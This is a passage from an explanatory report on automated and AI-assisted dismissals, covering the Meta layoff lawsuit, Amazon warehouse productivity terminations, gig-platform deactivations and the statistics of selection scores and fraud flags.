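The claim about activity monitoring has a similar gap. The plaintiffs say that Meta introduced the monitoring earlier in 2026, that an engineer announced it in an internal post few people would have noticed, and that at least some teams saw no request for consent. But Reuters' *Case against Meta is first to target AI use in layoffs* describes it as a recently paused programme to collect AI training data. Collecting keystrokes to train a model does not show that anyone used them to choose whom to lay off. The programme also had less than five months of data by 20 May, so it could not have penalised anyone for leave that ended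 in 2025. Token counts and performance ratings could cover earlier periods.

The plaintiffs all took, sought or had approval for protected leave in the previous two years, or asked for changes at work because of a disability. Ortutay and Olson count eight women who took maternity or pregnancy-related leave, four men who took parental leave and one woman who cared for a relative. These counts do not show that Meta laid off people who had taken leave at a higher rate, because people who took leave are more likely to join a lawsuit about it. Testing that would require layoff rates for everyone in the selection pools, with and without leave.

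In one allegation that does not depend on software, a man with a serious health condition says a manager warned him that he would be selected for the coming layoffs if he took medical leave. If that is true, a person knowingly held the leave against him, which would be easier to understand, and possibly easier to prove, than a score that fell because a dashboard had no data.

### Meta's answer

Meta denies that AI made any of the selections. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) summarises the company's main evidence, a sworn declaration from Linh Doan, an HR director. Doan stated that human business leaders chose whom to lay off based on job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of reporting structures. She also stated that nobody selected any of the plaintiffs because of leave, disability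 or another protected characteristic. Meta separately denied considering employees' AI use when identifying people for layoffs or reviewing their performance, according to a Reuters analysis in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because managers can make every decision themselves and still rely on a number that software helped produce. Meta lists past performance ratings among its criteria. According to another Reuters report, published in the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management, the plaintiffs say those ratings depended partly on how far employees had adopted AI. Meta denies this. Documents could settle the dispute by showing whether the company gave reviewers AI-use figures.

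Even if Meta is right about AI use, its list does not show how reviewers rated someone who had been away for half the year. Doan stated that nobody chose a plaintiff because of leave, but that could be true even if leave lowered a rating that a manager later read in good faith.

### The case in court

The plaintiffs had signed agreements to take workplace disputes to arbitration, a private process in which each employee brings a separate claim. The agreements make an exception for temporary court orders, and the plaintiffs are seeking only that kind of relief: they want Meta to keep them employed until arbitrators decide whether it broke the law. They lost access to Meta's systems on 20 May but stayed on the payroll, and the first of them were due to come off it on 22 July.

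The plaintiffs first asked for a temporary restraining order, which would have stopped the terminations at once. Judge William Orrick refused on 17 July, though he found "serious questions going to the merits". As Sellers explains, this meant the plaintiffs had met a lower standard but had not shown that they were likely to win. But their lawyers promptly quoted the phrase as confirmation that the core of the case was moving forward.

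The plaintiffs' main difficulty was a lack of evidence. *'Wave of the Future'* (Black, 2026) reports Orrick's observation that they "were not in the rooms where it happened". They could describe the dashboards they had seen at work, but they had nothing to rebut a sworn statement about how the list was compiled. According to The Standard, Orrick therefore felt he had to take Meta at its word. He did not rule that Meta's account was true, and Black quotes him as writing that disclosure of evidence in the arbitrations would be needed "to test the credibility of Meta's declarants".

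Orrick also found that most of the harm could be put right later. The law firm Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* lists five losses that the plaintiffs called irreparable: health insurance, protected leave time, unvested shares, immigration status, and the chance to undo the layoff once it was final. An arbitrator could compensate for all of these except immigration status with damages, back pay or similar remedies. Barbara Cowan, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, had told the judge there was "no do-over for bonding with a new baby". Meta's lawyer, Erin Connell, replied that the workers would lose only the employer's subsidy for their insurance and could recover the cost if they won.

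Four of the plaintiffs held work visas that Meta sponsored. Once their jobs ended, they would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Orrick thought this harm was probably irreparable, but he wanted more information before acting. He ordered Meta to explain by 23 July how and why it had selected those four. This requirement came closer than anything else in the July order to making Meta account for individual choices, but it covered only four of nearly 8,000 people.

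The plaintiffs' second request was for a preliminary injunction, which would last until the arbitrations ended. Orrick had said he might reconsider if they produced evidence of "whether and how AI was used". Their lawyers publicly asked current and former Meta employees to share what they knew, adding that Meta held "virtually all the relevant information".

At the hearing on 24 August, Orrick said the record did not persuade him that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). He thought their claims probably belonged in arbitration, where they could ask for an independent audit of the layoff decisions. These remarks were not a ruling, and it is unclear whether he has since issued one.

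A refusal would not end the discrimination claims, since it would decide only whether the plaintiffs kept their jobs while the claims were pending. An audit could settle the question the court couldn't, but the arbitrations are confidential, so the public might never learn the result.

### Oracle

The evidence that software chose people for layoff at Oracle in 2026 is far weaker. The claim goes back to one laid-off employee, who presented it as a guess. Retellings that leave out the word "guess" make it sound as if the employee saw how people were selected.

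The guess could be right. Workers often have reason to suspect an algorithm when a layoff seems arbitrary, but ordinary cost-cutting can give the same impression. A finance department may tell each division to save a fixed sum, and a manager three levels up may then cut highly paid employees without knowing what they do. Good employees lose their jobs, their direct supervisors are as surprised as they are, and everyone gets the same email at the same hour.

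The most direct evidence that Oracle used software to choose whom to lay off would be a file from before the notices went out that lists employees with scores and marks a cut line. Other strong evidence would be testimony from someone who ran the software or a manager who received a finished list, or an instruction to managers to justify any departure from the ranking. Oracle may well own software that could rank its staff, as many large companies do, but owning it is poor evidence of using it to choose layoffs.

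Without such documents, the results could help show whether an algorithm chose who was laid off. Suppose someone obtained the scores for a pool of 500 employees and found that the 50 people laid off had the 50 lowest scores. Managers choosing independently would almost never produce that result unless they had looked at the same scores. If the people laid off were merely older or better paid than average, that would raise questions about discrimination, but it would be equally consistent with selection by an algorithm or by a manager using a spreadsheet.

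### How leave lowers a score

Leave can easily lower a worker's score, whether or not it did at Meta. For example, two workers might each close 100 support tickets a week when they are working. If one works all 52 weeks of the year and the other is on leave for 26, the first closes 5,200 tickets and the second closes 2,600.

A ranking by yearly total would place the second worker below a colleague who produced 51 units a week all year, for a total of 2,652. Shorter leave has a smaller but still serious effect. A worker who takes 12 weeks off and produces 100 units a week for the other 40 ends the year with 4,000, less than someone who produces 77 a week without a break.

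Software can count leave against workers even without a record of it, because leave lowers their totals. Removing the leave field from the data therefore does not help. The software needs that field to correct for leave, but a manager who can see a column of absences can also hold them against people. Some managers in the 2026 ResumeTemplates.com poll already had AI weigh such absences.

### Dividing by time worked

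The obvious remedy is to divide each worker's output by the weeks they worked. Both workers in the example then score 100, including the one who took 12 weeks off. Holland & Hart advises employers to adjust for protected absences in roughly this way, and to check whether people on leave had an equal chance to build up each metric. Dividing by weeks worked removes most of the problem for simple counts of finished work.

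It does not allow for the weeks around the leave. People returning after six months have to catch up on changes and rebuild a queue of work. Suppose the second worker produces 50 units a week for the first four weeks back, 75 for the next four and 100 for the other 18. The total is 200 + 300 + 1,800 = 2,300 units, or 88 per week worked. A colleague who produces a steady 90 ranks higher, although the returning worker is faster once settled in.

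The employer could leave out those first eight weeks, which brings the average back to 100. But it would then be judging one worker on 18 weeks and everyone else on 52, and an average over fewer weeks varies more by chance. Suppose each worker's weekly output varies randomly around their usual level with a standard deviation of 20 units, and the cut line is at 92. A worker whose usual level is 100 would fall below the line by chance about once in 500 times with a full year of data, but about once in 22 with 18 weeks. The adjusted score is fair on average but still exposes the person who took leave to a much higher risk of a mistaken layoff. Using older data from before the leave would reduce that risk if the job had not changed.

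A worker who was away for the whole measurement period has no output and no weeks worked, so output per week can't be calculated. Software that fills the blank with a zero puts that person at the bottom of the list. The US federal formula handles a similar gap more sensibly by replacing a missing rating with the average of the employee's other two.

Adoption labels are harder to correct because they record the stage a worker has reached. If a company introduces an AI tool in January and a worker returns from leave in July, colleagues have had six more months of practice. Dividing the worker's tokens by weeks present gives a fair measure of use since July but doesn't account for the missing practice. The employer would have to compare the worker's label with those colleagues had after the same number of weeks with the tool, or leave the label out.

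Disability raises a different problem because the worker may have been present all year. Dividing output by weeks worked doesn't help someone who produces 80 units a week for 52 weeks while colleagues produce 100. If the shortfall comes from working four days a week instead of five, dividing by hours will fix it, because the worker produces 20 units a day like everyone else. If a condition slows the work itself, adjusting for time won't help. The employer then has to ask whether different equipment or duties would have raised the output, and whether the count captures what matters in the job. For example, a support agent may close fewer tickets because they get the difficult ones.

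Dividing by time worked also cannot correct a performance rating that leave has already lowered. Suppose a manager saw 2,600 units from a worker who worked half the year and gave a 3 instead of a 4. Dividing 3 by half a year would give 6, which is above the scale's maximum of 5. Someone has to redo the rating from the original records or exclude it. Until then, it can count against the worker in every later layoff that uses it, even if managers choose every name by hand.

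## Automatic dismissal in warehouses and on gig platforms

Unlike a layoff, automatic removal in Amazon's warehouses and on the large gig platforms is ongoing. Software checks each worker against a limit every shift or every trip, counts the breaches, and starts a removal when the count reaches a set number. With hundreds of checks per worker each year, even a rare error will eventually affect many workers.

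### Six warnings in twelve months

The clearest description of such a rule comes from a letter Amazon's lawyer sent in September 2018 to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that protects workers' right to organise. The lawyer was defending the dismissal of a Baltimore warehouse worker. The worker had alleged that Amazon was punishing complaints about a manager, but later withdrew the case.

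The lawyer replied that the worker had simply missed productivity targets. According to extracts in the NZ Herald, Amazon's system tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". A worker who received two final written warnings, or six written warnings in total, within a rolling 12 months was sent a termination notice. Managers could override a notice if the policy had been misapplied, but they had no control over the rates, so they could not stop a dismissal on the ground that a target was unreasonable.

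Bad luck alone could push some good workers over a limit like this. Suppose competent workers each have a 5% chance of a warning in any week, because of a jammed conveyor or a run of awkward items. They would average 2.6 warnings a year, but about 4.5% of them would get six or more. In a warehouse with 3,000 competent workers, that would mean more than 130 termination notices a year. The real weekly chance could be much lower than 5%.

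People were more involved in the Baltimore worker's case than the lawyer's phrase suggests. The system generated three termination notices. The worker appealed against the first and was retrained instead of dismissed. The second came when the warehouse was busy around Prime Day, Amazon's big annual sale, and it expired after someone decided it was "not a good week" for a dismissal. The worker was dismissed after the third.

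### Baltimore and Amazon's denial

To show that the worker had been treated like everyone else, the lawyer supplied a list of about 300 people dismissed from the warehouse in the same period. CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers* reports that these dismissals took place between August 2017 and September 2018 and amounted to roughly 10% of the workforce.

Lecher (2019) made the letter public in April 2019 in *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system to monitor & terminate employees*. An Amazon spokesperson confirmed that approximately 300 employees had "turned over in Baltimore related to productivity", but the company denied that software had fired them. In KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, Amazon called the idea "absolutely not true". It said its outside lawyer had made a mistake and it was correcting the record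 with the NLRB. It also told Lecher that supervisors could override the process.

Amazon has admitted the number but disputed that the dismissals were automated, and the NLRB never ruled on either point. The expired notice supports Amazon's denial to some extent, because if a notice could lapse, someone probably had to act on it before the worker lost the job. But that person received a finished notice based on criteria that the lawyer called "entirely objective", and could not question the rate behind it, which leaves little room for meaningful human review.

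Amazon also changed the targets, but told Lecher that it did so only when more than 75% of workers at a facility were meeting them. If it then raised them, the minimum would work partly like a ranking, because someone working at the same speed as before could fall below it when colleagues became faster.

Amazon later gave a much lower figure, saying in *The Amazon That Customers Don't See* (2021), a New York Times investigation republished by SHRM, that less than 1% of its terminations in 2019 were over work rate or idle time. That is hard to compare with the 300 dismissals in Baltimore. The Times found that Amazon's hourly workforce turned over at about 150% a year. At that rate, a warehouse of 3,000 would have about 4,500 departures a year, and 300 dismissals would be around 7% of them. Dismissals may have fallen by 2019, and Amazon did say they had been falling. Baltimore may also have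 been unusually strict, or Amazon may count terminations differently.

### Errors and idle minutes

Amazon's software measured mistakes and pauses as well as speed. Reuters' *Behind Amazon's 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) draws on personnel files that Amazon disclosed in an NLRB case. Gerald Bryson, who counted stock in the Staten Island warehouse, received a write-up in 2018 for making 22 errors among thousands of items, including counting 19 items in a bin that held 20. Six such notices in a year would have led to his dismissal. Bryson slowed down to count more carefully, and then received a write-up for counting 295 items an hour when the target was 478.

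Other workers received notices for even smaller lapses. One scanned 164 items an hour against a target of about 175, another made four mistakes in a week with more than 15,800 correct picks, and a third was inactive for six minutes. Amazon told Reuters that these examples did not reflect its current policies, and acknowledged that some managers had disciplined people when they should have coached them.

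The company issued more than 13,000 "disciplines" at its Staten Island warehouse in the year to April 2020, or about 2.5 for each of the roughly 5,300 employees there. The rate was about 3.6 per employee at a New Jersey warehouse and about one at a Connecticut warehouse. The totals combine warnings, suspensions and firings for any reason, so they do not show how many people lost their jobs for low productivity. The rates vary widely for a company that describes its criteria as objective, although employees at the three warehouses may have done different work.

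Amazon calls idle minutes "time off task". The worker's handheld scanner records each item, and software counts the gaps between scans. Privacy International's *Amazon tracks warehouse workers' "time off task"* says that bathroom visits, conversations and wrong turns all count. Raw Story's *New documents reveal harsh scrutiny Amazon workers toil under in warehouses* (2022) reports that, according to documents filed with the NLRB, 30 minutes in a day could bring a written warning and 120 minutes could bring dismissal.

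Managers were supposed to question the worker with the highest total and enter any legitimate excuse, such as a broken machine. The time counted against the worker until a manager entered an excuse. According to the Times investigation, one manager could track up to 100 people from a laptop, and workers could not easily see their own totals.

Dayana Santos's bus to Amazon's Staten Island warehouse was late one day, so her managers moved her to another department. After lunch she found her workstation occupied and walked around the warehouse looking for a free one, which added to her time off task. Amazon fired her that afternoon. When the company contested her unemployment benefits, an administrative judge ruled in her favour, noting that she had received no warning and that Amazon had not proved she was off task.

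In June 2021 Amazon announced that it would average time off task over a longer, unspecified period before speaking to workers about it. A worker who was idle for 130 minutes in one shift and 10 minutes in each of four others would average 34 minutes a shift, so such a change could have protected someone like Santos.

### Job-abandonment notices

During the pandemic, Amazon also dismissed people at the Staten Island warehouse because its records of their leave were wrong. In late April 2020 the company stopped offering unlimited unpaid time off and gave workers a week to apply for personal leave if they wanted to stay at home. Its back office in Costa Rica, which had a backlog of nearly 18,000 cases in early March, received another 13,500 requests in the last week of April.

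The Costa Rican staff approved leave in one system, and colleagues in Pune, India, had to copy the approvals by hand into a separate attendance system. If they were late, the attendance system recorded the worker as absent without permission. It then sent a notice threatening dismissal for job abandonment, and some workers were fired. A reviewer who checked only the attendance record would have confirmed the mistake, because the record itself was wrong.

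Dan Cavagnaro gave Amazon a doctor's note with a June return date, but could not reach anyone to arrange his return. He received job-abandonment notices and lost his job in July. Amazon offered him the job back after the Times asked about him. The company acknowledged that it had fired some people inadvertently but would not say how many. It said it had hired 500 people to process leave and had worked hard to contact employees before dismissing them.

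More than 25 current and former employees who had dealt with the leave system said the problem predated the pandemic. It may also have continued. Rutgers SMLR's *Amazon Fires Employees at Unionized Warehouse as Its Tactics Come Under Scrutiny* reports that in 2022 a worker, Mat Cusick, said Amazon had dismissed him for job abandonment while he was on leave to care for someone with Covid. Cusick had helped organise the warehouse's union and feared that this was a factor, so he may have been dismissed in retaliation rather than because of a faulty record.

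Internal records from 2019 showed that Amazon was almost 50% more likely to fire Black workers at the warehouse than white ones. Amazon said it could not confirm the figures without knowing more about their source. The figures include firings for misconduct and absence as well as productivity, so they cannot show whether the software contributed to the gap.

### Amazon's warehouses since 2024

Much less is known about the current system. *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a Senate HELP Committee report by staff working for Senator Bernie Sanders, describes three measures: the hourly rate, the time allowed for each task, and "unknown idle time", another name for time off task. According to the report, Amazon's leaders rejected an internal study's recommendation to change speed-related discipline to reduce injuries. Amazon publicly denies setting quotas. The staff conducted 135 interviews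 with workers but received only 285 documents from the company, so their account relies heavily on what workers told them.

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) reports on a two-year study of Amazon warehouse workers that included interviews with 16 of them. The study found that the work recorded by the system differed from the work people had done, and that someone had to intervene to correct it. Neither source establishes whether Amazon still uses the rule from 2018, or how many people it now dismisses for low productivity.

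Amazon's delivery platform, Amazon Flex, has a separate system. Its drivers are independent contractors who use their own cars and sign up for delivery shifts called blocks. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) reports that Amazon gives each driver one of four standings, "Fantastic", "Great", "Fair" or "At-Risk", and may deactivate drivers rated "At-Risk". The exact formula is unclear, but drivers understand that they lose standing if they cancel a block late, arrive late at the warehouse, or deliver parcels late or not at all.

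These records do not always show whose fault a delay was. Juan D., a driver in Houston, told Human Rights Watch that he set off an hour late because his warehouse was behind schedule. He worked past the end of his block but could not reach one address. Amazon lowered his standing from "Fair" to "At-Risk", and he said his emails explaining what had happened made no difference. In May 2025 Amazon told the organisation that automated technology does not terminate Flex drivers and that "there is always a human involved". Judges in Amsterdam have examined similar assurances in cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

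### Ratings, refusals and late deliveries

Customer ratings are the most familiar trigger for deactivation. Customers give a worker one to five stars, and a worker whose average is too low may lose access to the platform. Uber, Lyft and DoorDash all set a minimum. *Fired by An App* (2023), by the drivers' association Rideshare Drivers United and the civil rights group Asian Law Caucus, reports that drivers in some Uber services risk deactivation if their average is below 4.6.

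A few hostile customers can substantially lower a high average rating. The grocery platform Shipt averages a worker's latest 50 ratings, leaving out the lowest. If the lowest were included, five one-star ratings and 45 five-star ratings would average 4.6. Customers may also blame the worker for someone else's mistake. One Shipt worker received a one-star rating because the shop had run out of several items. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA delivery migrant workers incl. from Bangladesh, Türkiye allegedly subjected to deactivations*, couriers describe low ratings for food that restaurants had forgotten to pack.

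Ratings may matter less in deactivations than is often assumed. Rideshare Drivers United surveyed deactivated Uber drivers and found that their average rating was 4.8. Of the drivers who had received an explanation, 10% said the reason was a low rating and 42% said it was a customer complaint.

Platforms also track how many jobs a worker declines, cancels after accepting, or finishes late. American workers who decline jobs seem mainly to lose priority. Couriers in the top tier of a DoorDash pilot scheme must accept 70% of offers and complete 95% of the orders they take. Cancelling too many jobs can lead to suspension, and repeated suspensions may get longer. In Human Rights Watch's *Algorithms of Exploitation*, Susan, a driver in Nairobi, described being suspended for 24 hours, then three days, then longer. She said she accepted trips that felt unsafe because she wanted to protect her record.

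A platform's count of late deliveries can be wrong. In November 2020 Shipt told Sandra C., who worked in Austin, that more than 10% of her deliveries were late and that she had to take an online course. Her screenshots showed one late delivery out of more than 60 that month. She took the course anyway, but Shipt deactivated her for not completing it. She had to take it twice more before the company restored her account.

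### Location data and fraud flags

Platforms lose money when workers claim deliveries they did not make, and passengers face a safety risk when someone borrows or rents a driver's account. All seven companies that Human Rights Watch studied use location data to detect fraud. Shipt, Instacart and Lyft say they use it to check whether someone other than the account holder is working from the account.

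A platform can deactivate a worker over a suspicious record before the worker has explained it. The delivery company Favor deactivated Lucy M. for allegedly failing to complete an order. She sent photographs and location data showing that she had delivered it, and Favor restored her account a week later. Favor was her only source of income, and losing that week's pay left her behind on her rent. Location records are useful evidence for both workers and platforms, but a phone can lose its signal or place a driver on the wrong street.

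Document checks can also lead to mistaken deactivations. ABC7 Chicago's *Uber deactivation blunder* (2026) describes a driver whom Uber deactivated after wrongly flagging a valid document as fraudulent. A local drivers' group told the station that insurance cards cause the most trouble. Alleged use of false information or documents accounted for just under 20% of rideshare deactivations registered with the city in 2024, almost 32% in 2025 and more than 41% so far in 2026. The records do not separate real fraud from mistakes, so the increase could reflect more forgery, stricter checks or less accurate fraud detection.

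Where fraud is rare, false positives can outnumber correct flags. On a platform with 100,000 accounts, 1% of them fraudulent, a model that catches 95% of the fraudulent accounts would correctly flag 950. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the other 99,000, it would add 990 honest workers, just over half of the 1,940 people flagged.

The platform can truthfully report that its model clears 99% of honest workers, but a flagged worker needs to know what share of flagged accounts are fraudulent. That share depends heavily on how common fraud is.

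| Fraudulent accounts | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flagged workers who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 190 | 998 | 84% |
| 1% | 950 | 990 | 51% |
| 5% | 4,750 | 950 | 17% |

If the platform deactivates everyone on the list, 990 honest workers lose their income in the 1% case. If a second check clears 90% of the honest workers but also 5% of the fraudulent ones, the platform wrongly removes 99 workers and correctly removes about 900. This works only if the second check uses new evidence, because a reviewer who looks at the same score or the same faulty location record will probably repeat the error.

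A company could set its model to flag fewer people, but it would then miss more fraud. The company has an incentive to be strict because it loses money to the fraud it misses, while a wrong flag harms the worker much more than the company, particularly when other workers are waiting to take the job.

### Selfie checks and Pa Edrissa Manjang

Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Amazon Flex and others ask workers to take selfies, which software compares with a photograph on file. If the software finds no match, the worker may be locked out. The check can catch someone using another person's account, but it can also fail to recognise the account holder in poor light or after a change of appearance. The US standards agency NIST found in 2019 that commercial face-matching software failed to recognise women and people with darker skin more often than others.

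Small differences in accuracy matter more when workers have to pass the check repeatedly. At one wrongful failure per 1,000 checks, a worker who takes one selfie on each of 250 working days has a 22% chance of at least one such failure in the year. At three per 1,000, the chance is 53%. These figures assume that failures are independent, but software that handles one person's face badly will probably reject that person repeatedly. Requiring several failures before dismissing a worker then offers little protection, and can make the case against the worker look stronger.

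Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, began delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. According to the EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*, he had continual difficulties with the face checks. His lawyers at Bates Wells report that Uber Eats removed him in 2021, citing "continued mismatches" in his photographs. That October he brought a claim for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation. His union, which helped fund the case, argued that the number of selfies Uber demanded was itself racial harassment.

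According to Moss's *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim* (2024), Uber Eats tried to have Manjang's claim thrown out, but a judge refused in 2022 and largely confirmed that decision in 2023. The parties settled in March 2024 for an undisclosed sum. Because they settled before the final hearing, which BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly* (2024) says was due that November, no tribunal decided whether the software was biased. BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* reports that Uber Eats had reinstated Manjang and that he was still working for it.

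Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias* describes the check as a safety measure that Uber introduced to meet British licensing requirements. Uber defended the check, saying in Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles driver's biometric ID verification discrimination case* that the process includes "robust human review". If people did review Manjang's photographs, they either agreed with the software or failed to correct it. A hearing could have established what the reviewers saw and how long they spent on it.

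Other workers have reported similar failures. A British union documented at least 35 Uber drivers who had apparently lost access because of face-matching errors. The failure rate cannot be calculated from this count without the number of drivers checked.

### Complaints and background checks

In a complaint case, the main evidence is one customer's account, which may allege drunk driving, sexual harassment or something equally serious. The platform may suspend the worker while it investigates. Lyft says its safety staff contact the complainant and any witnesses, and examine messages and route data. If the driver appeals, another member of the team reviews the evidence.

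False complaints are hard to disprove when the driver does not know which trip they concern. In June 2025 Uber began notifying New York drivers in the app when a passenger complained and giving them a form to reply. Uber withholds some details to avoid identifying the passenger. That is a reasonable concern in a harassment case, but a driver cannot find the right dashcam recording without a time or place.

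Customer complaints can bring prejudice into dismissal decisions even when the software itself is not biased. Half of the drivers who told Rideshare Drivers United about racial discrimination by customers said the customer had then filed a complaint against them. The association also interviewed a Chinese immigrant whom a passenger had accused of blackmail over a lost phone. He had returned the phone and offered video evidence, but the company rejected his appeal.

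Background checks draw on criminal and driving records, and a driver can lose access to the app because of a new entry. Bienasz reports in Entrepreneur that Uber names problems with these checks as the most common reason drivers cannot get into their accounts, and that the company describes its reviews as "human-led". The record may be accurate but misread. In Seattle, Drivers Union's *2021 Annual Narrative Report* lists background checks as the most common early cause of unwarranted deactivations and gives accidents that were not the driver's fault as a typical example. Software that counts accidents would repeat such a mistake, which a person could correct by reading the accident report.

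### Surveys of deactivated workers

Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas between December 2022 and March 2023. Rideshare Drivers United hired a local worker in each of three cities to recruit others through social media and flyers. Of the 127, 40 said a platform had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those (fewer than 20 people) said it had later cleared them. Human Rights Watch believes this indicates a high error rate, but the sample was small and not random. Even a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way for a result close to half.

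In a larger California survey, Rideshare Drivers United and the Asian Law Caucus collected answers from 810 current and former Uber and Lyft drivers between April and July 2022. They recruited drivers through the association's members, Facebook advertisements and community groups, and offered the questionnaire in English, Spanish, Chinese and Arabic. Two-thirds of respondents reported a temporary or permanent deactivation, and 30% of those said they had received no reason.

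| Drivers in the California survey | Ever deactivated |
|---|---|
| Drivers of colour | 69% |
| White drivers | 57% |
| Born outside the United States | 70% |
| Born in the United States | 60% |
| No English | 86% |
| Limited English | 78% |
| Fluent English | 61% |

The gap between white drivers and drivers of colour is unlikely to be due to chance, given the size of the groups. However, the percentages are not adjusted for hours worked, and someone who drives 50 hours a week meets more customers than someone who drives 10. Recruitment could also have affected the gap if community groups mainly reached drivers who had come to them for help. The 86% figure is the least reliable, because only 3% of the sample, or about 24 people, spoke no English. Language could still plausibly matter, since a driver who cannot understand an English notice will find it harder to answer a complaint.

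Later surveys questioned only deactivated drivers, so they cannot show how common deactivation is. The Action Center on Race and the Economy's *Driven Out By AI* covers 727 drivers across the United States. Khafagy (2025) reports in *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* that the Taxi Workers Alliance, a drivers' organisation, collected 341 responses in New York, which the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund analysed separately.

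Wishnia's *NYC App-Based Drivers* reports that more than two-thirds of the deactivated drivers surveyed in New York had received no notice before losing access. Of those deactivated by Uber, 74% had a rating of at least 4.8. Of the 154 who had appealed to Uber, 95% were still deactivated. The Independent Drivers Guild, a rival group that Uber has partly funded, questioned where the responses came from and said it had won reinstatement in 90% of its own cases. The two appeal figures cover different drivers. The guild's cases include drivers with expired paperwork, which is easy to fix. Drivers who had already won an appeal also had less reason to answer a survey about unfair deactivation.

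None of these samples can be used to estimate an error rate, because people with a grievance are more likely to take part. For example, a platform might deactivate 1,000 drivers, 100 of them wrongly. If half of those 100 answer a survey but only 5% of the other 900 do, the survey will have 50 responses from wrongly deactivated drivers and 45 from the rest. More than half of the respondents will have been wrongly deactivated, although the true rate is 10%. The samples could also understate the error rate if the people most badly affected have left the work or never see the survey.

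Workers may also misjudge how a platform reached its decision. Kumar and Narayanan (2026), in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, interviewed 16 gig workers in India and found that workers attributed algorithms' decisions to people. American drivers who blame an algorithm could be blaming it for a person's decision.

To estimate the error rate reliably, an independent reviewer would have to examine the evidence in a random sample of deactivations. Compulsory reporting would at least end the reliance on volunteers for data. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Reporting Guide for Network Companies* (2025) requires platforms to report figures on deactivations, reinstatements and workers' preferred languages. But reinstatements are an imperfect count of errors, since some wrongly removed workers never appeal and a platform may give a second chance to workers it removed correctly.

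### The platforms' case

The platforms' strongest argument is safety. A company that ignores a true report of assault may send the same driver to another passenger that night. Lyft argues that requiring complainants to testify at a hearing could force victims to relive the experience, and that a dangerous driver could stay on the platform if they refused. These risks are a good reason to suspend a driver quickly after a serious allegation. They are a weaker reason to withhold the date of the trip, and they do not justify automatic removal for a late delivery.

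It is unclear how much danger these removals prevent. *Rideshare and Taxi Safety* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the available data do not fully capture assaults on drivers and passengers between 2021 and 2025. The New York survey replies that Wishnia quotes also give no figure for losses from fraud.

Lyft said the New York survey was "not grounded in reality" and that unnecessary deactivations hurt its business. Uber called restricting a driver's access a last resort and said it had permanently deactivated fewer than 2% of its New York drivers in the first half of 2025, largely because of fraud and safety incidents. Wishnia estimates this would be about 1,500 people.

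Uber's figure is compatible with the much higher numbers in the surveys. It covers only permanent deactivations over six months, while the California drivers reported any deactivation or temporary suspension they had ever had. At a constant 2% every six months, about 17% of drivers would be permanently deactivated within four and a half years, the average time the deactivated California drivers had worked for Uber. Uber's figure also includes both justified and mistaken deactivations, so it does not show how many of those drivers should have kept their accounts.

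## How well scores identify the weakest workers

A selection score with low reliability ranks workers partly by chance, because much of its variation is noise. A score can also have low validity, which means that it doesn't closely track what the employer means to measure and so ranks workers on the wrong thing.

A reliable score does not necessarily identify the weakest workers. Xsolla's activity rating may have been quite reliable, because someone who sends few messages in March probably sends few in April. But it left out the time programmers spent writing code, so even a perfectly reliable rating could have been a poor guide to who was doing the work.

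### A worker at the cut line

Suppose a company scores 1,000 employees once, with a reliability of 0.5, and lays off the lowest-scoring tenth. The scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of employees score between 90 and 110. The cutoff for layoffs is 87.2, which is 1.28 standard deviations below the average.

A worker's true level is the average score they would get if the company could measure them over and over in the same conditions. The shrinkage formula gives the best estimate of it from a single score:

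expected true standing = reliability × observed standing

Standing here means distance from the average. A worker exactly at the cut line has an expected true standing of 0.5 × −1.28 = −0.64 standard deviations, so this worker's true level is probably nearer 93.6 than 87.2. People at the bottom of a ranking tend to be weaker than average, but they have also had worse luck than average, and the formula corrects for the expected effect of that luck.

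Calculating the chance that this worker really belongs to the weakest tenth takes two more steps. True levels are less spread out than scores, which also contain noise. The standard deviation of true levels is 10 × √0.5, or 7.1 points, so the weakest tenth are workers with a true level below about 90.9. The estimate of 93.6 for this worker's true level is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 10 × √(0.5 × 0.5), or 5 points. The 90.9 boundary is 0.53 standard deviations below the estimate, and about 30% of a bell curve lies below that point. If the company lays off this worker, there is therefore about a 70% chance that the worker is outside the group it was aiming for.

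The score does better with people far below the cutoff. Of the 100 people the company cuts, about 47 are truly among the weakest 100, compared with 10 if it had chosen at random. About five are better than the average employee. If the company scored everyone again a year later, and nobody's true level had changed, only about 32 of the 100 would score in the lowest tenth again.

### More years of data

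Averaging several years of scores cancels out some of the luck. If one year's scores have reliability *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a *k*-year average as *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For example, if one year's scores have a reliability of 0.5, a three-year average has a reliability of 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75.

| Years averaged | Reliability | Expected true standing at the cut line | Chance that a worker at the line belongs to the weakest tenth | Of 100 people cut, number who belong |
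|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.64 | 30% | 47 |
| 2 | 0.67 | −0.85 | 34% | 58 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.96 | 37% | 64 |
| 5 | 0.83 | −1.07 | 39% | 71 |

Five years of data raise the number of correct choices from 47 to 71, but they improve accuracy much less for a worker at the cutoff. The chance that choosing this worker is correct cannot rise above 50% with any amount of data, because someone exactly at the cutoff is as likely to be just above it as just below.

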